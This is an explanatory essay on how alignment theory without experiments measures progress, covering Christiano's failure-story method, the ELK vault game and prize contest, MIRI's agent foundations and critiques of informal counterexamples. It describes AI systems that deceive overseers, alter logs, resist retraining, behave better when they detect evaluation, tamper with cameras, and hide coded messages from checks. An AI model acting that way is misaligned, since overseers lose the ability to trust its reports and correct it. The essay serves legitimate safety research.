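# How progress is judged in alignment theory that runs no experiments

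## Two kinds of alignment theory and what each would count as success

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. Most researchers in the field work by experiment. They train a model, test how it behaves, change the training and test again, and count a better result as progress. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats measurement as a condition for claiming any progress. The company relies on fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits meant to provoke bad behaviour.

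A much smaller group works on theory and runs no experiments. Its members look for ways that untried training methods could fail, prove theorems about idealised reasoners, or try to define terms like "agent" and "optimisation". They have no score to measure their progress, so they rely on other signs, and researchers disagree about how far to trust those signs.

The failure that most concerns these theorists is egregious misalignment. Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. An assistant would be egregiously misaligned if it deleted a file on purpose, altered the logs to hide it and then worked to avoid retraining, but not if it deleted the wrong file because it misread a request.

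### Why work on paper

The oldest reason for doing alignment theory without experiments is that the systems of concern do not exist yet. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned" only for AI that reasons better than people do and reliably pursues beneficial goals. To trust such a system, they argued, its builders need to know exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular machine should be expected to solve it. Researchers can study the problem now, though they can't work on the machine until one exists.

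They also doubted that good behaviour in tests would be enough. In their example, a 2002 experiment, a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and selection) was supposed to design an oscillator. Instead, it used the tracks on a circuit board as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A system cleverer than its designers could presumably find many more such solutions once it left the test setting for a world with more to exploit.

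Deception makes the problem with tests worse, because a deceptive system has a reason to pass them. Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, observes that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them. A system that only wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would therefore look aligned in every evaluation. Recent models provide some evidence that behaviour can shift during evaluation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The comparison comes from a couple of days' work in one environment, and peralice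 calls it tentative.

Anthropic's own audits support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's figures for a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But, as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

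*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its success rate substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was the true one. So some of these models probably fail tests because they guess wrongly what the tester wants, rather than because they are scheming. The result weakens any general claim that current models behave better in tests than in real use. It is less reassuring about a future deceptive model, because Hsu and Arnesen could find the gap only by observing models in real use, and a model waiting for its chance to escape control would do its harm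 there.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who took up alignment theory at the start of 2022, writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that other sciences advance by building prototypes and improving instruments, but people may get only one chance to build a powerful AI safely. Altair thinks this makes theory unusually important, and that others should meanwhile experiment on the systems companies are building anyway.

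In 2014 theorists had almost nothing to experiment on that resembled the systems they feared. Christiano now thinks the guess he published in 2016 about what transformative AI would look like describes AI in 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes on the way to broadly superhuman systems to be smaller still. If he is right, the lack of similar systems to test is now a much weaker reason to work without experiments. The possibility of deception is a somewhat stronger reason than it was, since some models can now tell when they are being tested.

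### Worst-case research

One kind of alignment theory, called worst-case research, looks for a training method that stays safe however the unknown facts about machine learning turn out. The safety of a given method usually depends on such facts, such as what large neural networks learn and how they will behave in new situations. This research is done mainly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC considers a model aligned if it is trying to be helpful and honest, even if it makes mistakes.

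The work alternates between proposing a method and looking for a failure story, a plausible account of how the method leads to egregious misalignment. In a simple example from Christiano, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each plan it might carry out. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video they would rate highest. The AI also understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans would secretly take control of the cameras and feed them a false scene, which can look better than anything that could really happen, so the AI picks one of those plans. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rules the method out because he sees nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world.

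The goal is a training method that is precise and competitive, and for which nobody can find a failure story. "Competitive" means that developers who adopt the method give up little in cost or performance compared with those who train without it. Otherwise, developers would keep using unsafe methods. In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that looked this good. He would also count a general explanation of why every method fails as a kind of victory, since it would at least show what makes alignment hard and what extra assumptions a working method would need.

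Neither outcome would prove that a method is safe. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments, backed by some years in which people tried and failed to find a failure story. Someone then has to implement the method, and he expects that to take orders of magnitude more work than the theory. Researchers start on paper mainly because it is fast. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it does behave, so they can discard most ideas without building them. ARC acknowledges that worst-case research may miss methods that fail in some contrived case but would work on every network anyone will train.

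ARC's current work differs quite a bit from the camera story. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it settled in 2025 on the narrower goal of predicting a network's average output from its structure at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes this programme as a technical bet that could visibly fail within six to twelve months.

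### Ideal-agent theory

The other style is ideal-agent theory, the attempt to describe mathematically how an agent should reason and decide. Its practitioners also call it agent foundations or highly reliable agent design. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) ranks it among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, did the most to develop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He soon concluded that aligning such an AI would be a problem in its own right, and from 2013 to 2018 the institute concentrated on the mathematics it thought alignment would need.

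Soares and Fallenstein say they wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea of it before they could explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they claimed that this order is too dangerous when mistakes can kill people.

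Part of such a theory already exists, and its limits show what is still missing. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff set out an idealised prediction problem in which an agent receives a stream of ones and zeros from its environment and must predict what comes next. The environment can be anything a computer program could generate, with simpler programs counted as more likely, and the agent is scored on how well it predicts. This specifies which environments the agent should consider, how much weight to give each, and how to measure its success. But Solomonoff's agent is outside its environment and connected to it only by the stream of data. A real AI is a program running on hardware inside the world it predicts, and it can change that hardware or lose it. Soares and Fallenstein listed open questions that included what the right prediction problem is for an agent in that position, how an agent should make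 decisions, how it should handle mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust the reasoning of a successor more intelligent than itself.

The end product is a complete and principled description of reasoning and decision-making, ideally with an argument that no other description would do. It need not be a program anyone could run. Altair compares the hope to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies in general. Altair wants a formulation of what an agent is that would let people answer similarly general questions about what agents will do and how to build them safely.

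MIRI has largely stopped working on this kind of theory and now campaigns for a halt to AI development. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such research would give significant results in time. The theory continues elsewhere on a small scale. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people.

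### Progress and its signals

A commenter on Altair's agenda found the subject important but worried, "how would we know if we were making real progress?" The same worry applies to worst-case research. Progress means getting closer to the final goal, which for both styles is a safe AI system. Theorists can't observe how close they are, so they look for a signal of progress, something visible now that they take as evidence that they are getting closer.

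Four signals do most of the work in alignment theory:

- A counterexample, in mathematics, is a case that refutes a general statement; in worst-case research it is a failure story strong enough to rule out a proposal, and researchers count it as a signal both when they find one and when they defeat one.
- A theorem is a statement that someone has proved from stated assumptions.
- Deconfusion is work meant to make a subject thinkable without contradiction or muddle, before anyone answers a question in it.
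- Uptake is other researchers using, extending or endorsing an idea.

A signal of progress can differ from actual progress, as an example from engineering shows. An engineer designs a road bridge and calculates that the deck will sag 12 millimetres under forty tonnes, well within what the steel can bear. Her calculation is a signal. Before the bridge opens, she parks forty tonnes of loaded trucks on it and measures the sag. If she measures 30 millimetres, something in her design or her assumptions is wrong, and she can still strengthen the girders. If she does this at each stage of each bridge, she has a feedback loop, which is a repeated check, independent of her own opinion, that shows whether the last step was right while she can still change the next one. A collapse ten years later would also be independent of her opinion, but it would come too late to fix that bridge.

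Three questions help to weigh any signal, hers or a theorist's.

**How easily can success appear without real progress?** Her calculations can come out perfectly even if she has forgotten the wind. The truck test is less likely to mislead, although passing it on a calm day shows little about a gale.

**Can an outsider check it?** Another engineer can redo a bridge calculation without trusting the engineer who first did it. If a senior colleague instead glances at the drawings and says they look sound, the town paying for the bridge can rely only on that colleague's reputation.

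Alignment theorists have no track record they can use to check whether their results lead to safe AI. Bridge calculations deserve trust because engineers have long compared them with whether the bridges stood.

Commenters on *My research methodology* disagreed about this comparison with bridges. One pointed out that most conceivable bridges would fall down, yet anyone could make money betting that newly finished ones will stand. Another replied that the bet depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can do the equivalent in alignment. A third noted that people built bridges for thousands of years before they had exact models, and suggested that quite a few of those bridges fell.

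Alignment theorists have no track record to cite, so they rely on arguments about why their results should matter. For worst-case research, the argument includes a stage where someone builds the method and experiments could expose problems that the failure stories missed. Ideal-agent theory is further from practical use. Even a correct theory would have to fit the systems that companies actually build, and engineers would have to find a use for it before those systems became too powerful to correct.

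## Counterexamples: ruling out a proposal by describing how it fails

In mathematics, one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The number 2 disproves the claim that all prime numbers are odd, however many odd primes there are. Worst-case researchers likewise abandon a method once they have one plausible story of how it could fail.

### How Christiano searches

In *My research methodology*, Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a way of training a powerful AI with no protection against misalignment. He proposes an algorithm that should match the benchmark's abilities safely, and rejects it if he can tell a plausible story in which it turns out egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

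If he can't think of a failure story for a whole family of algorithms, he specifies one of them in more detail, because a concrete algorithm is easier to break than a vague one. If he has a story, he adds detail to it. For the AI that fakes its camera footage, he might say which configuration files it changed to open a security hole, and which harmless-looking email brought in an outside attacker. The detail may show that the story is incoherent, or that it depends on something strange that researchers would be willing to assume away. If the story survives, he designs a new algorithm to handle it. When he runs out of algorithms, he looks harder for contradictions in the stories, and he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules out some of the stories.

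One of Christiano's own stories, about imitative generalisation, failed this check. Imitative generalisation is a proposal to search for knowledge that people can use instead of training a network nobody understands. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano compared it to searching for the best reference manual to give a team of people. The training process scores each manual by how well the team predicts the data using it. The hope is that people who know what the AI would have known can tell when someone has hacked the cameras.

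In the failure story, the best manual simulates the world atom by atom. It predicts the video perfectly, because the team can read the video file off the simulated computer. But the search leaves out any entry explaining which atoms make up a person or a camera, because adding one would make the manual longer without improving any prediction.

Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. He revised the story so that the AI reasons roughly about some things, but still in terms that are lower-level than people's or alien to them. He could find no contradiction in that version, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

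Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano knows when a story of failure is good enough that he should go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, so he has "a pretty low bar". A low bar suits a search for methods that work in the worst case, but it also makes proposals easy to refute. Critics dispute whether such informal refutations are as rigorous as they look.

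Christiano's two "victory conditions" are a precise algorithm that he can't break and, as a lesser success, a general account of why alignment may be impossible. In 2021 he put the chance of the first at 25–50%, an estimate he said rested largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". In the same essay he guessed there was a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter.

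### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), is the fullest published example of the method. It describes the search for a training strategy as a game between two players, Builder and Breaker. Builder proposes a strategy, and Breaker describes a test case, which is a hypothetical world where the strategy might fail. Builder says what model the training should produce in that world, and Breaker describes a bad model it could produce instead. Builder can then argue that the test case contradicts itself or that training would favour the good model. If the argument works, Breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise, Builder needs a new strategy.

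Their game moves Christiano's camera example into a vault, where an AI protects a diamond with machinery that its owners don't know how to operate. As before, the AI picks actions whose predicted footage people like, and some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor, the part of the AI that predicts the footage, must somehow represent the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterwards, and the problem is to extract that knowledge.

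Builder first proposes attaching a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will keep answering honestly in situations they can't follow.

For a test case, Breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a web of variables linked by probabilities, so that observing some of them lets you infer likely values for the others. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's net has one for what occupies each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

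- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and gives its location.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including the part the predictor expects, and works out what a person would conclude from watching it.

People answered every training question correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers in training and get the same scores. They differ only when a plan fools people, in which case the translator reports the theft and the simulator says the diamond is safe. Nobody knows which reporter training would produce, and under the rules of the game that uncertainty is enough to rule out the proposal.

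Breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away makes a good test case. Having the thief replace the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would make a poor one, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is robbery.

### Seven rounds of the game

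Builder first tries to improve the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who is watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits one, and the colleague checks for three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied the colleague would now give wrong answers in training. But Breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who still uses only human concepts but checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter passes the new training but fails later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person understands.

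So Builder suggests that AI assistants teach people about transistors, and about whatever else the predictor knows. Breaker replies that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its numbers step by step to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that also has to explain it to people. A competitive method can use only a little extra computation, so people might never learn everything the predictor knows.

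Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, and turned to the reporter's internal structure. Builder now adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total = errors on the training questions + penalty

Neither reporter makes errors in training, so training picks the one with the smaller penalty. Builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the translator.

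A complexity penalty is meant to favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours, which sounds simpler. But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows. The translator's complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy for a translator if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, and harder if it uses molecules, atoms or fields. If the translator's complexity has no upper limit, it eventually exceeds the simulator's, and the penalty then favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic and that physics has only finitely many layers, but they expect other mismatches between human and machine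 concepts to have the same effect.

**Penalise computation time.** The penalty is meant to favour the translator, which can look up results that the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. A very large predictor is no longer enough to give Breaker a counterexample. Looking things up among ten trillion variables may be slow, but the simulator has to do the best inference it can on a hard problem, so it may slow down too. Breaker also has to assume that the training questions never require very hard inference. Builder could try to include some that do, such as a question about an encrypted message, but they might defeat the translator too and so give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, since someone might still devise a set of questions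 on which the translator stays faster.

Builder proposes to discourage reliance on late results by penalising the reporter for all the computation behind each variable it reads. The predictor computes its predicted video last, so the simulator, which needs that video, should get a larger penalty than the translator, which needs only the earlier variables for the diamond. Breaker responds with a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will then steal the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A dishonest reporter can answer "safe" without reading any further, while an honest one must also read the later variables that show what the robber does, so it gets the larger penalty.

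One proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language, and would produce gibberish with any other. The simulator reads only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. Breaker responds with a simulator that has memorised what its predictor looks like, runs a quick check, and outputs nonsense if anything has changed. Memorising a huge predictor would normally take a lot of space, so Breaker assumes that this one has a short description despite its size, as a physical simulation might if a few laws governed all of its atoms.

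One proposal is to penalise inconsistency by comparing the reporter's answers across many situations. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, the reporter is probably a simulator. Breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, perhaps with less work than honest translation would take. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight".

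Breaker won or at least survived every round, but had to assume more each time. By the later rounds, the predictor had to be enormous yet easy to describe, the training questions had to be easy enough for a simulator, and there had to be cases where the AI could foresee what people would believe before it knew the truth. Christiano and colleagues took this as progress. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any penalty that preferred the translator. Now they had several that seemed to work against the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty remained. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

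Their reading is reasonable, since a failure that needs four unusual conditions is narrower than one that needs only one. But they had no way to measure how much narrower, or to tell how many more rounds would pass before Breaker ran out of conditions to add. One would expect clever people to produce a long series of refutations, each a little harder than the last, whether or not the problem has a solution.

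### Paying outsiders to play

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to play Builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample published so far. An entry could win by forcing Breaker to add something new to the test case, even if it did not solve the problem. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

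*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), answers some early suggestions. One was to have another AI design an experiment that would reveal any tampering with the vault. That AI might tamper with the vault and present the result as a discovery. Builder could guard against this by counting steps, assuming that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than staging it afresh. But suppose that tampering which took 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo, and so to expose. Exposing a 200-step job then takes only 10 steps, but exposing a 2,100-step job takes 200, which is enough for an AI to rig an untouched vault and show off the damage. The most thoroughly corrupted vault would therefore look the cleanest. ARC claimed only that such failures were possible, and left it to Builder to show that they weren't.

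According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging a little under $8,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000. In the first round, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

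ARC sorted the entries into families by the counterexample that defeated them, and its main families covered about 90% of the submissions. Some of them were:

| Builder's idea | Breaker's counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Reward a reporter whose answers vary even between situations that look the same on camera | The reporter varies its answers at random, inventing a story that fits the footage |
| Reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task | The reporter passes the second AI coded messages through its choice of details |
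| Require answers to change only slightly when the predictor's internal state changes slightly | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression works by simulating a human |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor starts using a completely different model of the world, and simulating a human is the easiest way to cover it |

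The most popular idea by far, which ARC credited to sixteen people or teams, was helping a second AI. ARC gave an entry only an honourable mention if the reporter could send its messages just by varying the wording of its answers, because ARC thought a reporter could practically always do that. Other entries prevented this by limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat those entries, Breaker had to assume that the reporter could still choose freely among details nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption and paid these entries full prizes.

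The contest gave ARC a crude way to score refutations by how much Breaker had to assume. ARC made all the judgments, and acknowledged that many were fuzzy and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. It also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean a proposal had little value.

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had not expected so many people to converge on the same ideas. Their agreement is some evidence that ARC had already covered most of the ideas that are easy to find, but it would be stronger evidence if the entrants had approached the problem separately. They had all been referred to the same report, with its vault and two reporters, and ARC had told them which directions it found promising.

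### What a refutation shows, and what a failed search shows

A sound counterexample permanently rules out a proposal. Builder can change the proposal or add an assumption, but can't make the original work in the case that broke it. The best counterexamples rule out many proposals at once, as contest prizewinner Abram Demski argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Some form of the human simulator, for example, accounts for nearly every defeat in the ELK report and the contest.

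A method that fails in one imagined case might still work in practice. Demski thinks readers often miss this and treat Breaker's objections as predictions. For example, alignment researchers often warn that an AI trained by reward might seize control of the reward signal. Whether or not they expect this to happen, their point is that rewards alone can't rule it out, because an AI that wants the reward itself scores just as well in training as one that wants what its trainers intended.

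A commenter on Demski's essay objected that the game can mislead researchers. If they drop simple methods whenever someone imagines a danger, they end up searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter would rather ask which training conditions make the danger real, a question that thought experiments on today's models could help answer. Demski replied that Builder is free to make this argument, and that researchers can always return to a proposal they set aside. Demski's version of the game does let Builder argue that a method will probably work, but in the ELK report any possible failure, however unlikely, rules out a strategy. A researcher who cares about what will probably happen should therefore treat ARC's discarded proposals as unproven, and some may be worth testing.

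When nobody has found a counterexample to a proposal, the only evidence is that a search failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how long and how well. Suppose a proposal has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the searchers would find such a flaw 90% of the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance to about 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. When nearly every earlier proposal has failed, 95% may be a fairer starting figure than 50%, and then a failed search by even the better searchers leaves about a 66% chance of a fatal flaw. In alignment theory, nobody knows how good the searchers are, because they have no track record.

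Christiano made a related point to Filan about testing trained models. If people search for a long time for an input that makes a model do something terrible and find none, they have some reason to worry less, but such inputs may still exist and be extremely hard to find. He therefore wants to make the search as easy as possible, for instance by letting people alter the model's neurons directly instead of looking for an input that would have the same effect. A theorist can similarly help Breaker by specifying a proposal precisely, since a vague one may survive for a year only because it is hard to attack.

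In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi suggested to Christiano that it was misleading to call work on paper fast just because a single failure story is easy to think of. Showing that an algorithm is safe requires a claim about all plausible stories, and Shimi guessed that such a claim would require understanding the algorithm's behaviour after all. Shimi also noticed that Christiano was aiming for something weaker, an algorithm for which "we can't think of" a plausible failure rather than one that has none.

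Christiano accepted that description but thought the difference would not matter for a long time. As long as failure stories come easily, researchers can move quickly from one algorithm to the next. Once they reach an algorithm they can't break, he was unsure how close it would be to working, but he suspected it would have the right basic shape, especially if they were good at thinking of failures. He said researchers should then try to explain why no failure story is possible, and a good explanation might amount to a strong argument for safety. If they can't find one, they should keep trying both to break the algorithm and to explain why it can't fail, and start to give applied work more priority. ARC had a counterexample to every strategy in the ELK report and to each of the main families of contest entries, so none of them reached that stage.

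## The charge that informal counterexamples only look rigorous

Anyone can check that 2 is both prime and even, so it settles the claim that all primes are odd. Nobody can check in the same way that an AI would recruit an outside attacker by email to help fake its camera footage. Several researchers have questioned whether such stories are as rigorous as the word "counterexample" suggests. No single critic makes the whole case, but their complaints fit together into one argument:

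- Researchers reject a proposal when they can tell a "plausible" story of its failure, but they have no agreed standard of plausibility.
- The people who tell the stories also judge them.
- Nobody can make a story about the world fully precise, so nobody can settle by calculation whether it works.
- Researchers treat the story as a refutation anyway and drop the proposal.
- The search therefore moves away from methods that might work.

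If all of this is true, a long list of refuted proposals mostly records what researchers found easy to imagine.

### What counts as plausible

Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, calls *My research methodology* his favourite of Christiano's essays, but Pace's review describes the essay's main standards as "all judgment calls". Someone has to decide when a failure story is plausible, when an algorithm is precise enough and when it looks doomed enough to drop. Pace credits the essay with letting readers tell these judgments apart from the technical claims.

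Another commenter pointed out that the method depends heavily on the first of these judgments. It amounts to ordinary paranoia if a story only has to be logically and physically possible, and to the caution a good company would exercise anyway if the story has to be likely. Christiano replied that plausibility is a spectrum and he saw no need to draw a firm line. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. With that standard, researchers know which direction to work in, but not when to abandon a particular proposal.

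In the same discussion, Rohin Shah showed that a loose standard for counterexamples would rule out every proposal. Whatever the training method, one can say that the AI will eventually meet a situation its designers never considered, and that something it learned may misfire disastrously there. Nothing known about the world contradicts this story. Christiano said that he would only start from such a story, then ask what the AI had learned, what the new situation was, and why the two together would lead it to kill people. He can keep asking for more detail, but at some point he has to accept the story as plausible enough, and he agreed that this takes discretion. Shah did not object to the method but did not expect to be able to reproduce Christiano's intuitions.

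The complaint about plausibility is correct, and the main consequence is that outsiders can't easily apply the standard. Asking for a mechanism does help. In the ELK contest, a counterexample in which the reporter sent coded messages defeated one family of proposals, and another in which the predictor stored facts as sentences defeated a second. Shah's general story would have defeated both without showing how the two families differed.

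### Judging one's own stories

*AI safety mindset*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies a maxim from cryptography to AI. The maxim is that anyone can create an algorithm he can't break himself. The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. The article adds that people may be reluctant to search hard for problems in their own designs, even when they have told themselves to.

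The maxim is a warning about trusting your own proposals, whereas the critics worry about researchers trusting their own objections. Christiano makes both proposals and objections, so he could be biased in either direction. He wants to find an algorithm that survives, so he has a reason to look for flaws in his failure stories. But once he has published an argument that a whole family of methods fails, he also has some reason to want that argument to be right.

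The ELK contest brought in outsiders, and some of them found counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), so people outside ARC can play the breaker's role. It seems harder for them to tell what ARC's own counterexamples rule out. One entrant submitted two short proposals and was told that existing counterexamples were broadly intended to cover them. The entrant, who had read the report closely enough to cite a page number, then posted both proposals under ARC's contest announcement and asked why they didn't qualify. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one entrant and the proposals were sketchy. But in mathematics, someone who learns that 2 is an even prime can tell which claims this refutes without asking the person who discovered it.

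### Graphs, stories and secrets

Theorists who design ordinary algorithms also look for hard cases, but they can write theirs out in full. One of Christiano's examples is a graph (a set of points joined by edges) made up of two densely connected clusters with only two edges between them. The algorithm explores the graph by moving from each point to a random neighbour. If each cluster has 1,000 points that are all joined to one another, the algorithm is at the end of a connecting edge about 2 times in 1,000, and from there it crosses about 1 time in 1,000. It therefore changes cluster about once in 500,000 steps, which a reader can check by redoing the calculation or running the program.

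Christiano concedes that no one can complete a story about the world in this way, because "there is just too much stuff happening", and that this gives ordinary theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. But he thinks the difference is usually one of degree. Ordinary theorists rarely write out the whole graph either, and they learn to trust vague descriptions by repeatedly making them more precise. He says researchers can make most of his stories precise in the places that matter. For example, if the AI in a story reasons by logical deduction, they can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, and then show why it ends up misaligned in a toy scenario.

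This answer is good for some steps of a failure story and poor for others. In the ELK report, the setup implies that the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers in training. But nobody can calculate whether training a real network would produce the simulator, and the verdict on the proposal depends on that.

Christiano's main precedent is cryptography. In its early years, he says, cryptographers told stories about how someone could learn something about your secret. These stories gradually developed into definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing useful about a message's contents from its encrypted form. In one standard test, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and has to say which it was. A scheme passes if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably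 better than 50%. The simplest form of RSA, a famous encryption method, fails because it always encrypts a given message in the same way, so the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches. This attack is still a story about how someone learns a secret, but nobody has to judge whether it is plausible.

Most branches of theoretical computer science move quickly past the stage of informal stories. Christiano attributes this partly to taste, since theorists have become less willing to do work that is hard to formalise. Very few people have tried his approach to alignment, so he doesn't think it has clearly spent longer at this stage than a new field normally would.

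Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked why the comparison with cryptography did not make Christiano "a lot more pessimistic", as it had made Dai. Even a security proof applies only to the attacks its definitions cover. Dai asked what Christiano would do if researchers could never become very confident in the definitions, assumptions and proofs behind an alignment method.

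Christiano agreed that security proofs leave gaps. He expected that he could take almost any practical system with a claimed proof and quickly describe attacks the proof did not rule out. But he drew a more hopeful conclusion, since in his experience theorists usually think of the attacks in advance, and systems fail because people don't care enough about security to act on the warnings. He also doubted how well the comparison with security fits, because alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary in the first place. He said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

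A case from 2026 gives Dai some support. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview discovered new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one of which was under official evaluation as a candidate for resisting quantum computers. If experts can miss an attack on an exactly specified scheme, a few years without a convincing failure story would be weak evidence for an alignment method. But an exact specification still helps once someone has found an attack, because other cryptographers can check whether it works, whereas an alignment researcher who disliked a failure story could dispute its plausibility for years.

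Cryptographers also have a limit on their adversary that alignment theorists lack. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, points out that most cryptographic guarantees assume an attacker with limited computing time, and that the usual tools would fail against an attacker without that limit. Nobody has a comparable bound on how capable a future AI will be, apart from very loose limits set by physics. Shimi thinks researchers must find a useful bound, enforce one, or find a solution that works without any.

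The history of cryptography therefore shows that a rigorous field can begin with stories, which is enough for Christiano to answer someone who dismisses stories altogether. It gives much less reason to expect that alignment stories will eventually become rigorous. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a numerical standard for part of its work, but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that it still has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the word it uses to describe the estimates it wants.

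### A story that failed its own check

Christiano's story about imitative generalisation is a test of whether the method corrects itself. He dropped the first version, with its atom-by-atom manual, because he judged it impossible. In the version that replaced it, the AI uses a rougher model in unfamiliar terms. He calls the story more exotic than his others, and he included it partly to show how far he was willing to stretch "plausible".

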